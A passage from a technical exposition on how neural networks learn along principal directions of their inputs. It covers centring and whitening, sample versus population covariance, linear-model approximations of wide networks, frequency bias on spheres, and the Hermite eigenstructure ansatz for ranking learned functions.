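Hacohen and Weinshall use a similar argument to explain why networks take longer to fit random labels than true ones. On average, the variance of random labels is spread equally across all principal directions of the training set, including those the network learns very slowly. The true labels of natural images tend to correlate with the high-variance directions, which the network learns faster, so the loss falls sooner.

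### Centring, rescaling and whitening

The equations so far assume that the inputs have mean zero. Raw pixel values have a positive mean because they are never negative. For inputs with mean μ, the same derivation holds with Σ replaced by Σ + μμᵀ and b replaced by b + ȳμ, where ȳ is the average target. The μμᵀ term usually adds one very large eigenvalue.

Le Cun and colleagues calculate the eigenvalues for d independent coordinates, each with mean m and variance v. One eigenvalue is v + dm², along the direction in which all coordinates increase together, and all the others equal v. For images of 784 independent pixels spread evenly between 0 and 1, this gives one eigenvalue of about 196 and 783 eigenvalues of 0.083. The network learns along the first direction about 2,350 times faster than along any other. Because the largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate, the network also learns along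 the other directions much more slowly than it could if that eigenvalue were absent.

Along this direction the network learns something close to a constant. In the example, the dot product of an image with μ varies by only about 2% from image to image, so the output rises or falls almost equally on all of them. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) show in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* that networks often begin by learning the best constant answer, which for squared loss is the average target. If 10% of the images have a target of 1 and the rest have 0, the network first learns to output about 0.1 for every image. If the targets average zero, the best constant is zero, and the large eigenvalue has little effect on the outputs.

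This early constant phase seems likely on ordinary image data. Rubruck and colleagues found that, in samples from three standard image collections, the leading eigenvector of the matrix of dot products between images was nearly constant across the images. They also trained convolutional networks without bias terms on handwritten digits. With the original images, the networks' outputs moved towards the average target early in training. This early move disappeared when the researchers placed each class of digit in its own part of a larger image, so that images of different classes no longer overlapped.

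Subtracting the mean from every input removes μμᵀ and leaves only the data covariance. A constant mode can still come from a bias term, a learnable number added to a layer's output, which contributes a constant c to the kernel even if the bias starts at zero. For centred inputs, the network then learns the average target at rate c, separately from the principal directions. A bias on the final output gives c = 1, so in the three-direction example the network would learn the average target as fast as the middle direction and more slowly than the strongest.

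Le Cun and colleagues extend the argument to hidden layers, since each unit receives inputs from the layer before it. Outputs between 0 and 1 have a positive mean, which creates a large eigenvalue for the next layer. This explained why networks trained faster with tanh, which is symmetric around zero, than with the logistic function, which is always positive.

Rescaling all the inputs by a factor s multiplies every rate by s² and so preserves the order of learning, whereas rescaling a single coordinate generally changes it. Many practitioners divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, which removes the effect of the units but leaves correlations unchanged. Two coordinates with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 have principal variances of 1.9 and 0.1, so the network still learns their sum 19 times faster than their difference.

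Whitening goes further and transforms the inputs so that the variance is 1 along every principal direction. All the fitted shares then become 1 − e^(−kt). In the three-direction example, each would be 39% at t = 0.5, so no direction would be learned first. If there are more examples than input coordinates, training still ends at the same function but passes through different ones on the way. Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2021), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, point out that whitening can do harm. If the strong directions carry the signal and the weak ones mostly carry noise, a network trained on the original data learns the signal first, and training can stop before it fits much of the noise. Whitening removes this advantage because the network then fits both at the same rate.

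When there are no more examples than input coordinates, whitening makes the training inputs orthogonal, so under the dot-product kernel a step on one has no effect on the network's output on the others. If the training and test inputs are whitened together, and there are still no more of them than coordinates, every test input is also orthogonal to every training input, and training never changes the output on it. Wadia and colleagues prove a version of this for nonlinear networks whose first layer is fully connected and has random initial weights that favour no direction. The predictions of such a network depend on the inputs only through their dot products, so after this kind of whitening its test predictions carry no information about the correct targets.

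### Sample covariance and population covariance

The averages in the covariance equation run over the n training examples, so the matrix that controls training is the sample covariance, which differs from the population covariance of the distribution the examples come from. If δ is the difference between the true coefficients and the current ones, the average squared error on new inputs is δ·Σδ plus any noise, where Σ is now the population covariance. Each part of δ shrinks at a rate set by the sample covariance, while the population covariance determines how much the remainder adds to the error. *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders* (2026) draws the same distinction for linear networks that learn to reproduce their inputs. When the population variances are unequal, the population loss depends on how closely the sample's principal directions line up with the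 population's, as well as on the sample variances.

A finite sample creates an order of learning even where the population has none. Suppose that the population variance is 1 along every direction. For large d and n, Le Cun and colleagues give the range of the non-zero sample variances as

(1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))²

With four times as many examples as coordinates, the variances range from 0.25 to 2.25, so the network learns some directions nine times faster than others purely because of which examples were sampled. With a hundred times as many examples as coordinates, the range narrows to between 0.81 and 1.21. The ratio of the largest variance to the smallest is greatest when n is close to d, where the smallest variances approach zero. In simulations with 100 input coordinates, Le Cun and colleagues found that training took longest when the number of examples was also about 100.

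With fewer examples than coordinates, at least d − n sample variances are zero. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017) describes these directions as a frozen subspace, in which the network learns nothing. Small but non-zero sample variances lead to the worst overfitting. If a direction has variance 1 in the population but 0.25 in the sample, fitting noise along it gives a fully trained model four times as much error on new inputs as it would if the sample variance were 1. Directions with small sample variances are also the slowest to train, so stopping early avoids much of this error. Ali and colleagues show that early stopping has an effect close to that of ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. If training stops at time t, the expected squared error in the coefficients is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with a penalty of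 1/t.

The sample also affects b. A strong direction that is unrelated to the target in the population will nearly always correlate with it by chance in the training set. With 100 examples, a direction of variance 4 and unrelated targets of variance 1, the typical chance coefficient is about 0.05. This changes the outputs by about 0.1, a tenth of the targets' standard deviation, and the network learns this chance relationship as quickly as it would a real one along the same direction. With 10,000 examples, the change in the outputs is about 0.01.

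## When a nonlinear network behaves like a linear model

Hu and colleagues proved that, on a certain kind of high-dimensional data, a two-layer nonlinear network makes almost the same predictions early in training as a linear model trained alongside it. The two agree mostly because of the geometry of the inputs. While they agree, the network fits each principal direction in the time already derived.

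Suppose the inputs are centred and scaled so that the variances γ₁, γ₂, … have a mean of 1, and write ρ = x·x′/d for a pair of inputs. If the coordinates are independent and have equal variance, all the inputs have almost the same length, about √d. For two different inputs, ρ is typically about 1/√d in magnitude and can have either sign. In 1,000 dimensions that is about 0.03, so any two inputs are almost at right angles.

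### Expanding the first layer's kernel

Take the two-layer network from before, with output weights of +1 or −1, and train only its first layer. Its kernel is

K₁(x, x′) = ρ × average of φ′(wⱼ·x/√d) φ′(wⱼ·x′/√d)

where the average runs over the hidden units. Across random weights, the two weighted sums are normal variables with variance close to 1 and correlation close to ρ. If ρ were zero they would be independent, and the average would be the square of the mean slope. A small correlation changes it in proportion to ρ:

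average ≈ ζ² + cρ

Here ζ is the mean of φ′(g) and c is the square of the mean of gφ′(g), where g is a standard normal variable. Multiplying by ρ gives K₁ ≈ ζ²ρ + cρ². The last step replaces ρ² with its average over pairs of inputs, which is (γ₁² + … + γ_d²)/d². The result is

K₁(x, x′) ≈ (ζ² x·x′ + ν²)/d, where ν² = c(γ₁² + … + γ_d²)/d

This is the dot-product kernel with k = ζ²/d, plus a constant that acts like a bias term.

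The ReLU has slope 0 or 1 with equal probability, so ζ = 1/2. The mean of gφ′(g) is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, so c is about 0.159, and ν is about 0.40 if every variance is 1. The error function, erf, is S-shaped much like tanh, and its slope is (2/√π)e^(−z²), which gives ζ = 2/√(3π), or about 0.65. The mean of gφ′(g) is zero by symmetry, so ν = 0.

In the earlier four-dimensional example, two inputs 60 degrees apart had ρ = 0.5, and the input weights contributed 0.167 to the kernel. The linear term alone gives 0.125, which is 25% too low. At ρ = 0.03, the exact contribution is 0.00764 and the linear term gives 0.00750, which is 2% too low.

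### Why the error needs the spectral norm

The constant of size 1/d matters even though the typical linear term is √d times larger. The linear terms have mixed signs and partly cancel when the kernel matrix multiplies a vector of residuals, but the squares ρ² are all positive, so their average adds up over thousands of examples. For a ReLU network with all variances equal to 1, the constant gives the kernel matrix an eigenvalue of about 0.159n/d, compared with 0.25n/d for each linear direction. The network therefore learns the average target at about 64% of the speed of a linear direction.

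Because of the same cancellation, the remaining error should be measured by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The outputs change at a rate given by the kernel matrix times the residuals, so the spectral norm of the error limits how wrong the predicted rates can be for any set of targets. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, ignores cancellation. A 10,000 × 10,000 matrix of random signs has a Frobenius norm of 10,000 but a spectral norm of only about 200. If every entry is +1, both norms are 10,000.

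After the average of ρ² is included in the constant, the remaining fluctuations are of order 1/d with mixed signs. There are n² of them, so their Frobenius norm is about n/d, which is as large as the eigenvalues of the linear kernel. A Frobenius bound therefore cannot show that the linear part dominates, however large d is. Hu and colleagues bound the spectral norm of these fluctuations by roughly n/d^1.25, which becomes negligible compared with n/d as d grows.

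They also checked this numerically, with 10,000 Gaussian inputs and an erf network of width 20,000. The spectral norm of the error fell as d^−1.26 and the Frobenius norm as d^−0.72. The linear kernel falls as 1/d, so the error relative to it shrinks in the spectral norm but grows in the Frobenius norm as the dimension d increases.

### The forerunner in random matrix theory

The bound on the fluctuations uses a method from El Karoui (2010), in *The spectrum of kernel random matrices*, which predates the neural tangent kernel by eight years. El Karoui studied matrices with entries f(xᵢ·xⱼ/d), where f is a smooth function and n and d grow in proportion. If the inputs are linear mixtures of independent coordinates and the largest variance stays bounded, the matrix approaches the following sum in spectral norm:

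f′(0) XXᵀ/d + [f(0) + f″(0)(γ₁² + … + γ_d²)/(2d²)] 11ᵀ + υI

The rows of X are the inputs, 11ᵀ is the matrix of ones, and υ = f(1) − f(0) − f′(0) when the variances average 1. The second-order term was the hard part of the proof. El Karoui averaged the trace of the fourth power of the fluctuation matrix. This trace is the sum of the fourth powers of the matrix's eigenvalues, so it limits the largest one. It is also a sum of products of four entries, and most of these products average to nearly zero.

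For the first layer of a ReLU network, the formula gives the coefficients 1/4 and 0.159/d found above, plus a new term, υ = 1/4, which corrects the diagonal. The kernel between an input and itself is 1/2, but the linear approximation gives only about 1/4. The correction adds 1/4 to every eigenvalue, while a linear direction of variance 1 has an eigenvalue of about n/(4d). The correction is therefore negligible when the number of examples n is much larger than the dimension d, which is why Hu and colleagues require n to exceed d by a growing factor.

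When n and d are comparable, the correction remains and each example has extra influence on its own output. Sahraee-Ardakan, Emami and colleagues (2022), in *Kernel Methods and Multi-layer Perceptrons Learn Linear Models in High Dimensions*, show that this extra influence affects predictions on new inputs in the same way as the penalty in ridge regression, so the kernel model can fit its training targets exactly and still predict like a penalised linear model.

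El Karoui was interested in kernel principal component analysis, which statisticians use to find nonlinear structure in data. The theorem implies that in high dimensions this method may only be doing ordinary linear analysis. The result depends on f being nearly straight over the narrow range of ρ, which has width about 1/√d. *The Spectral Norm of Random Inner-Product Kernel Matrices* (2015) treats functions that bend within that range. The eigenvalues are then distributed like those of a linear kernel matrix plus a random symmetric matrix, so the nonlinear part no longer disappears.

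### The theorem

Kernels that are close at the start do not guarantee that the predictions stay close during training. The main theorem of Hu and colleagues establishes both for a network that trains only its first layer. The inputs must be centred linear mixtures of independent coordinates without heavy tails. Their variances must average 1, and the largest must stay bounded as the input dimension d grows. Centred Gaussian inputs qualify if their variances meet these conditions. For some fixed α between 0 and 1/4, the sample size n and the width m must both be at least of order d^(1+α), and the learning rate must be well below d. The theorem also uses paired initialisation, which makes the network's output start at zero.

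Under these conditions, with high probability, the network and the linear model stay close for every step up to

T = c d log d / η

where c is a constant. Their mean squared difference on the training inputs is at most d^(−α/4), and a similar bound holds on new inputs from the same distribution. It does not hold for arbitrary inputs, so the two models could still disagree strongly on inputs that the distribution rarely produces.

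After t steps, the linear model leaves a share e^(−ζ²γⱼηt/d) of each coefficient unfitted. At the time limit T, this share is d^(−cζ²γⱼ), which becomes small as d grows unless γⱼ is close to zero. If all the variances are bounded away from zero, the network therefore follows the linear model almost all the way to the best linear fit.

The theorem requires only that the targets lie between −1 and 1. They could be random or depend on the inputs in a very nonlinear way. Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian and the target is +1 if the first two coordinates have the same sign and −1 otherwise. The input–target covariance is zero, so the linear model learns almost nothing. The theorem implies that the network's outputs also stay near zero until at least step T, though it may be able to learn this target later.

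In the proof, each training step increases the difference between the two models by an amount proportional to the kernel's spectral error, so the difference grows at most in proportion to t. The weights move a total distance of at most about √(d log d), compared with an initial length of about √(md). For the ReLU, Hu and colleagues also bound how many hidden units can switch on or off for any input. The condition on the width comes from this part of the proof, because a much smaller width would bring the random initial kernel close enough to its average but might let the kernel drift too far during training.

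Earlier guarantees based on the neural tangent kernel usually needed very large widths. This theorem allows the width to be much smaller than the number of examples, and the kernel can change substantially after step T. However, the bound is numerically weak. Since α is below 1/4, the exponent α/4 is below 1/16, and 1,000^(−1/16) is about 0.65. For targets of size 1, a mean squared difference of 0.65 is too large to count as agreement. The theorem shows that the difference vanishes as the dimension grows, but its size for a particular network has to be measured experimentally.

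### The second layer and the length of the input

Training the output weights adds a second kernel, the average over hidden units of φ(wⱼ·x/√d)φ(wⱼ·x′/√d). Its expansion also contains ζ²ρ, so training both layers doubles the linear part to 2ζ²ρ. It contains another term as well, the product q(x)q(x′), where

q(x) = ϑ₀ + ϑ₁(|x|/√d − 1) + ϑ₂(|x|/√d − 1)²

The constants are the means of φ(g), gφ′(g) and (½g³ − g)φ′(g). Together they approximate the average activity of the hidden units on x, which depends on x only through its length. For erf, all three constants are zero. For the ReLU, ϑ₂ is zero and the other two are equal, so q(x) is 0.40|x|/√d. The comparison model is therefore linear in its parameters but generally not quite linear in x.

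Since the lengths are nearly equal, q is nearly constant and mainly affects the average output. It adds about 0.159 to the kernel for every pair of inputs, and this amount does not shrink with d. A ReLU network with 784 inputs of variance 1 learns this mode about 250 times faster than any linear direction. The outputs therefore still move towards the average target early in training, even when the inputs are centred and the network has no bias terms.

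The network cannot learn this constant without also learning some dependence on length. If training along this mode raises the average output to 1, an input 10% longer than average gets an output of about 1.1. Hu and colleagues tested whether this matters by training a ReLU network on Gaussian inputs with the target |x|/√d + ReLU(a·x), where a is a fixed vector. They compared its test loss with the losses of their predicted model and a simpler model with constant q. The predicted model's loss followed the network's much more closely.

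The length term would be harder to notice with most other targets. For Gaussian inputs, |x|/√d has a standard deviation of about 1/√(2d), which is 0.10 for d = 50 and 0.025 for d = 784. Photographs can vary much more in length, because high-contrast images are longer vectors than low-contrast ones. Dividing each centred image by its own standard deviation makes all the lengths equal and q constant.

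A nonzero mean activity ϑ₀ also makes the conditions of the theorem stricter, because it creates a large eigenvalue. Up to constant factors, the requirements are:

| Layers trained | Mean activity ϑ₀ | Minimum width | Learning rate well below |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Any | d^(1+α) | d |
| Second | Zero (erf, tanh) | d^(1+α) | d/log n |
| Second | Nonzero (ReLU) | d^(2+α) | 1 |
| Both | Zero | d^(2+α) | d/log n |
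| Both | Nonzero | d^(2+α) | 1 |

A width slightly larger than d is therefore enough for training the first layer, and for training the second layer if the mean activity is zero. The proof requires a width above d² for training the second layer of a ReLU network, and for ordinary training of both layers with any nonlinearity. For 784-pixel images, d² is more than 600,000.

### Experiments with two and four hidden layers

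In practice, much narrower networks behave in the same way. Hu and colleagues trained both layers of an erf network on Gaussian inputs with d = 50. The network's width was 256, well below the d² = 2,500 that the theorem would require. The targets were the signs of the outputs of another erf network with five hidden units. They used 20,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples.

For about 1,000 steps, the training and test losses of the network were indistinguishable from those of the linear model. The linear model then reached its best fit and stopped improving, while the network's loss kept falling. The two models' outputs on five individual test inputs also agreed closely in the early phase, so the match in average loss was not just a coincidence. When the researchers varied the input dimension d, the difference between the two models shrank as d grew.

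This experiment is a good test of whether the early function is linear, but a poor test of the order in which the network learns that function's parts, because all the population variances were equal. With 400 examples per dimension, the sample variances would range only from about 0.90 to 1.10.

Their second set of experiments used CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and horses, 10,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. They shrank each image to 8 × 8 pixels in three colours, so d = 192. They trained a fully connected network of width 512 and a convolutional network with 256 channels, each with four hidden layers and erf units. They set the learning rate to about a hundredth of what the largest eigenvalue would allow, to show the early phase in detail.

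The test residuals were split into two parts to see which part of the task the networks were learning. The residuals on 2,000 images form a vector with 2,000 entries. The outputs of any linear function of the pixels on those images lie in a subspace of at most 192 dimensions. A linear model can reduce the part of the residual inside this subspace but can never change the part outside it. For the first 1,000 steps or so, both networks matched the linear model and made almost no progress on the part outside the subspace. After that, they began to reduce it.

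The early agreement was also very good on full-size CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 inputs, and on handwritten digits, though it did not last as long for the convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

### How far the argument extends to other architectures

For a fully connected network of any depth, the infinite-width kernel depends only on the two inputs' squared lengths and their dot product. If the lengths are nearly equal and the dot products are small, the kernel can be expanded in the same way, and the leading terms are again the linear kernel and constants. Hu and colleagues suggest that the remaining terms should also be small in spectral norm, but they do not prove this for deeper networks.

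Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues prove that kernel regression trained by gradient descent makes the same predictions on new inputs as a suitably scaled and penalised linear model, at every step of training, in the limit where the number of training examples n and the input dimension d grow in proportion. They extended El Karoui's theorem to kernels that depend on the lengths of the inputs as well as their dot product, which includes the infinite-width kernels of fully connected networks. The result covers deep networks in the lazy regime, but not finite networks whose kernels change during training.

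Gu, Du and colleagues (2024) obtain a related result in *"Lossless" Compression of Deep Neural Networks* for data drawn from a mixture of Gaussian clusters. The kernel matrices of a large family of deep fully connected networks have asymptotically equivalent spectra, even if some of the networks have weights and activations limited to −1, 0 and 1, up to a scale factor. This fits the idea that in high dimensions most details of the nonlinearity have little effect on the initial kernel.

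A convolutional network applies the same small filter at many positions, so its kernel depends on the similarity between corresponding patches of the two inputs. To leading order, each pair of patches contributes an amount proportional to their dot product. If the patches wrap around the edges, every pixel appears in the same number of patches, so the sum of these contributions is proportional to the dot product of the whole inputs, and the linear term does not depend on the local structure.

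Hu and colleagues prove this for a network with one convolutional layer, erf units and no pooling. The proof covers the infinite-width kernel when each input coordinate is independently +1 or −1 and the filter covers somewhat more than √d of the d coordinates. The filter must be fairly large because two short patches can easily be similar by chance. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour image covers 27 numbers, while √d is 14 for the shrunken images and 55 for the full-size ones. This may be one reason the agreement ended sooner on full-size CIFAR-10, although real pixels are not independent and the networks in the experiments had four hidden layers. Nobody has proved the corresponding result for such networks.

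### Inputs that are not nearly at right angles

The assumptions about the data are easy to check. El Karoui recommends plotting a histogram of the inputs' squared lengths divided by d and another of ρ for pairs of inputs. The scaled squared lengths should cluster tightly around a single value, and ρ should cluster tightly around zero. If they don't, results from this kind of random matrix theory are unlikely to help.

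Some failures are mild. For example, uncentred images of 784 independent pixels between 0 and 1 have cosines of about 0.75 with one another, far from zero. Because the cosines cluster around 0.75, one can expand the kernel around that point instead. For the first layer of a ReLU network, the slope there is about 0.57, compared with 0.25 at zero, and the constant term is much larger. The kernel is still close to linear in the centred inputs, so the main change is to the rates.

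Near-copies among the inputs are more of a problem for the linear approximation. Suppose s training images are almost identical. The ReLU kernel between any two of them is 1/2, while the linear approximation gives about 1/4, and the difference adds up to an eigenvalue of about s/4. A linear direction of variance 1 has an eigenvalue of n/(4d). With 10,000 images in 192 dimensions, n/d is about 52, so with a group of 50 near-copies, the nonlinear part of the kernel already affects their outputs as quickly as the network learns a typical linear direction.

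In low dimensions the approximation fails for ordinary data too. For example, when inputs are spread evenly around a circle (d = 2) and the first layer of a wide ReLU network is trained, the kernel's eigenvalue is 0.125 for linear functions, which go through one cycle around the circle, and 0.056 for functions that go through two. By the time the network has fitted half of the linear part of a target, it has also fitted about 27% of the two-cycle part, so there is no early phase in which the network is close to linear.

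Data with many coordinates can behave like low-dimensional data if a few directions dominate. The typical size of ρ is 1/√D, where D = d²/(γ₁² + … + γ_d²) is an effective dimension. When all the variances are equal, D = d. If one direction out of 1,000 accounts for half the total variance, D is about 4 and a typical ρ is 0.5. The largest variance is then 500, which violates the assumption that the largest variance stays bounded.

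El Karoui analysed such data in a second paper, *On information plus noise kernel random matrices* (2010). Each input is the sum of a low-dimensional signal and high-dimensional noise of comparable length. For kernels that depend on the dot product, the kernel matrix is, to leading order, the one the signal alone would give, and it keeps its full nonlinear form. For kernels that depend on distance, the noise changes the kernel function slightly but does not make it linear.

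Suppose the circle lies in a 1,000-dimensional space, where position on the circle accounts for half of the variance and noise spread evenly over the other 998 directions accounts for the rest. For the first layer of a wide ReLU network, the eigenvalues are about 0.063 for linear functions of the position, 0.010 for two-cycle functions, and 0.000125 for a linear function along any one noise direction. The network therefore learns the two-cycle functions about six times more slowly than the linear functions of the position, but about 80 times faster than linear functions of the noise. The covariance still correctly predicts the order in which the network learns the linear functions, but not that the two-cycle functions, which are nonlinear, come second.

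Natural images also have a few dominant directions, but two of Hu and colleagues' choices made close agreement with the linear model on CIFAR-10 more likely. They standardised every image to have mean zero and variance one, which removes differences in overall brightness and contrast. They also used erf, whose symmetry removes the even terms from the expansion, so the first correction to the linear kernel is cubic in ρ. A ReLU network trained on unstandardised images might depart from the linear model sooner.

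## Ranking nonlinear functions by how soon they are learned

Under a fixed kernel, a network learns each mode at a rate set by the mode's eigenvalue. Ranking nonlinear functions by how soon the network learns them therefore requires finding the kernel's modes and eigenvalues on the data. Exact forms are known mainly for very symmetric data. For other data, an approximate formula gives the ranking from the data covariance and a few numbers that describe the kernel.

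### Inputs spread evenly over a sphere

When inputs are spread uniformly over a circle or sphere centred at the origin, the infinite-width kernel of a fully connected network depends only on the angle between two inputs. This symmetry determines the modes, whatever the network's depth or nonlinearity. They are sine and cosine waves on a circle, and spherical harmonics, which generalise these waves, on a higher-dimensional sphere. Each harmonic has a whole-number frequency equal to the degree of the polynomial that describes it, so a constant has frequency 0 and a linear function has frequency 1.

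Depth and nonlinearity affect only the eigenvalues. In the earlier example of a circle, a ReLU network without biases had an eigenvalue of 0.125 for one cycle and 0.056 for two. The eigenvalue is zero for three cycles and every larger odd number, so this network can never learn those functions. Adding biases makes these eigenvalues nonzero. If the inputs have length 1 and the biases start at zero, the kernel for training the first layer is, up to a constant factor, (1 + cos ψ)(π − ψ)/4π. With this scaling, the eigenvalues for one, two, three and four cycles are 0.113, 0.028, 0.0056 and 0.0038. The network takes about four times as long to learn two cycles as one, and 20 times as long to learn three. At higher frequencies, doubling the frequency roughly quadruples the time.

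*The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) reports how long networks took to train on inputs from a circle placed at a random orientation in 30-dimensional space. In four kinds of network, including one with ten hidden layers and residual connections, training time grew as the target function's frequency raised to a power between 1.94 and 2.15.

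Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020) explain in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* that, for inputs with d coordinates, the time to learn frequency κ grows as κ^d when κ is large. They also found that depth affects learning times at low frequencies. For inputs on a circle, the kernels of deep networks imply that frequencies 6 to 10 take only slightly longer to learn than frequencies 1 to 5, which is not true of shallow networks.

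The κ^d law describes high frequencies when the number of dimensions, d, is fixed. When inputs have thousands of coordinates, low frequencies matter more, and the eigenvalues for polynomials of degree ℓ shrink roughly as 1/d^ℓ. In 1,000 dimensions, a typical network therefore takes on the order of 1,000 times as long to learn a quadratic function as a linear one.

### Uneven density

Real inputs are denser in some regions than in others. Basri and colleagues solved for the modes of a two-layer ReLU network when the density on the circle is constant within each of several regions. Inside a region of density p, a mode is a wave of frequency κ, and its eigenvalue is approximately

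λ = p/(πκ²)

Each mode has one eigenvalue, so it must oscillate faster where the data are denser. If three regions have densities in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, the mode's frequencies in those regions are in the ratio 1 : 1.41 : 2.

A target that oscillates at the same frequency κ everywhere is therefore a mixture of modes, and the network fits it sooner in the dense regions. Basri and colleagues proved that fitting it over the whole circle takes a number of steps proportional to κ²/p*, up to logarithmic factors, where p* is the lowest density. In their experiment with densities in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, the network's median learning speeds in the three regions were in the ratio 1 : 1.96 : 3.89.

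For higher dimensions, Basri and colleagues conjecture a learning time of κ^d/p*, based on experiments. On an ordinary sphere, with one hemisphere two, three or four times as dense as the other, the network learned the denser half 1.76, 2.45 and 2.99 times as fast. These ratios are clearly below the conjectured 2, 3 and 4, and they attribute the gap to the experiments' sensitivity to sampling. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) proves that networks still learn low frequencies first on more general uneven data.

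Uneven data density can make early stopping less effective at preventing a network from fitting noise. A wave of frequency 2 in a region of density 1 takes as long to learn as a wave of frequency 4 in a region of density 4. If the signal has frequency 2 and the noise has frequency 4, a network trained long enough to learn the signal in the sparse region has already learned much of the noise in the dense region.

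### Hermite polynomials and level coefficients

Nobody can estimate the density of photographs in thousands of dimensions, but their covariance is easy to measure. *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formula, the Hermite eigenstructure ansatz, that describes the inputs by their covariance alone. An ansatz is an educated guess about the form of a solution, to be checked afterwards.

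The guess for the modes comes from Gaussian data. Let zⱼ be the input's component along principal direction uⱼ, divided by its standard deviation √γⱼ. The normalised Hermite polynomials of a single coordinate begin

h₀(z) = 1, h₁(z) = z, h₂(z) = (z² − 1)/√2, h₃(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6

If z is a standard Gaussian variable, each polynomial hₖ(z) has an average square of 1, and the product of any two different ones averages zero. The plain powers of z lack the second property, since the product of z² and the constant 1 averages 1. For several directions, the proposed modes are products such as h₂(z₁)h₁(z₃), which has degree 2 in the first direction and 1 in the third.

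The level coefficients c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on describe the kernel. For inputs of the same length, the kernel of a fully connected network can be written as

K(x, x′) = c₀ + c₁ x·x′ + (c₂/2)(x·x′)² + (c₃/6)(x·x′)³ + …

Karkada and colleagues use the root-mean-square length of the data as the common length. If a mode has degree a₁ in the first principal direction, a₂ in the second and so on, with total degree ℓ, its predicted eigenvalue is

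λ = c_ℓ γ₁^a₁ γ₂^a₂ …

For linear functions, the formula gives c₁γⱼ, the rate from the covariance equation with k = c₁. For a quadratic function, it multiplies two variances, so quadratic functions of the highest-variance directions may be learned before linear functions of the low-variance ones.

### Deriving the formula in one dimension

Let x be a Gaussian variable with mean zero and variance γ, and suppose that each term of the kernel is much smaller than the one before, so that c₁γ ≪ c₀, c₂γ ≪ c₁, and so on. The constant term then dominates, so the leading mode is close to the constant function 1, with eigenvalue c₀. The next term is c₁xx′. Since x is already orthogonal to the constant function, rescaling it to x/√γ, which is h₁(z), gives the second mode, with eigenvalue c₁γ.

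The quadratic term introduces x², which overlaps with the constant because its average is γ. Subtracting the average and rescaling gives (x²/γ − 1)/√2, which is h₂(z). Removing the overlap with earlier functions in this way is called the Gram–Schmidt process. Since x² = γ[1 + √2 h₂(z)], the quadratic term of the kernel contains

(c₂/2)(√2γ)² h₂(z)h₂(z′) = c₂γ² h₂(z)h₂(z′)

so the eigenvalue is c₂γ². Continuing with x³ gives h₃(z) and c₃γ³.

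With two directions, expanding (x·x′)² also produces the term 2x₁x₂x₁′x₂′. Its factor of 2 cancels the one in c₂/2, so the mode z₁z₂ has eigenvalue c₂γ₁γ₂.

### What is proved for Gaussian data

Karkada and colleagues proved two theorems for Gaussian data with any covariance. The first covers the Gaussian kernel, exp(−|x − x′|²/2σ²), whose modes and eigenvalues approach the predicted ones as its width σ grows. The second covers kernels that depend only on the dot product and whose level coefficients fall by at least some factor from each degree to the next. The error shrinks in inverse proportion to this factor.

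In both limits the kernel approaches a constant, but the theorems still give the relative sizes of all the smaller eigenvalues, which determine the order of learning. The convergence is slower for modes of higher degree.

The exact solution for the Gaussian kernel shows how large the formula's errors can be. In one dimension with γ = 1 and σ = 6, the linear mode's eigenvalue is 0.0263 times that of the constant, and the formula gives 0.0278. For the quadratic mode, the exact ratio is 0.00069 and the formula gives 0.00077. With σ = 1, the formula wrongly predicts the same eigenvalue for every mode, but each eigenvalue is actually 0.38 times the previous one.

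In the concurrent paper *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data*, Wortsman and Loureiro (2025) proved that, for dot-product kernels on Gaussian data, each eigenvalue lies within constant factors of the same product of variances, and that these constants do not depend on the dimension. Their result does not require fast-falling coefficients, but a constant factor could still change the order of two modes with similar eigenvalues. In *Learning between the peaks*, Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro (2026) removed this uncertainty in one limit by proving that, for polynomial kernels, the ratio of the true eigenvalue to the predicted one approaches 1 as the effective dimension of the data grows to infinity. They conjecture, but do not prove, that Hermite polynomials can replace the true modes when measuring how much of a target lies along each.

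### The three-direction example with curved functions

The earlier example had principal variances of 4, 1 and 0.25 and a linear kernel with k = 1. Now add a quadratic term, with c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0.05. The formula gives:

| Function | Eigenvalue | Half-time | Share fitted at t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest direction, z₁ | 4 | 0.17 | 86% |
| Middle direction, z₂ | 1 | 0.69 | 39% |
| Square of the strongest, h₂(z₁) | 0.05 × 4² = 0.8 | 0.87 | 33% |
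| Weakest direction, z₃ | 0.25 | 2.77 | 12% |
| Strongest times middle, z₁z₂ | 0.05 × 4 × 1 = 0.2 | 3.47 | 10% |
| Strongest times weakest, z₁z₃ | 0.05 × 4 × 0.25 = 0.05 | 13.9 | 2% |
| Square of the middle, h₂(z₂) | 0.05 × 1² = 0.05 | 13.9 | 2% |
| Middle times weakest, z₂z₃ | 0.05 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.0125 | 55 | 0.6% |
| Square of the weakest, h₂(z₃) | 0.05 × 0.25² = 0.003 | 222 | 0.2% |

The network learns the square of the strongest direction third, well before the weakest linear direction, even though the kernel's coefficient for quadratic terms is 20 times smaller than for linear terms. The square of the weakest direction takes 256 times as long to learn as the square of the strongest.

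The formula is an approximation in this example. One can calculate the exact eigenvalues for Gaussian data and a kernel with no terms above the second degree. Those of the linear functions and of the products of two different directions match the table, but those of the squares are affected by the squares' overlap with the constant. If c₀ is 20, so that the coefficients keep falling by a factor of 20, the square of the strongest direction has an exact eigenvalue of 0.78. If c₀ is 1, the eigenvalue is 0.47 and the mode is a mixture of the square and the constant. It still comes between the middle and weakest directions.

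### What this implies for a ReLU network

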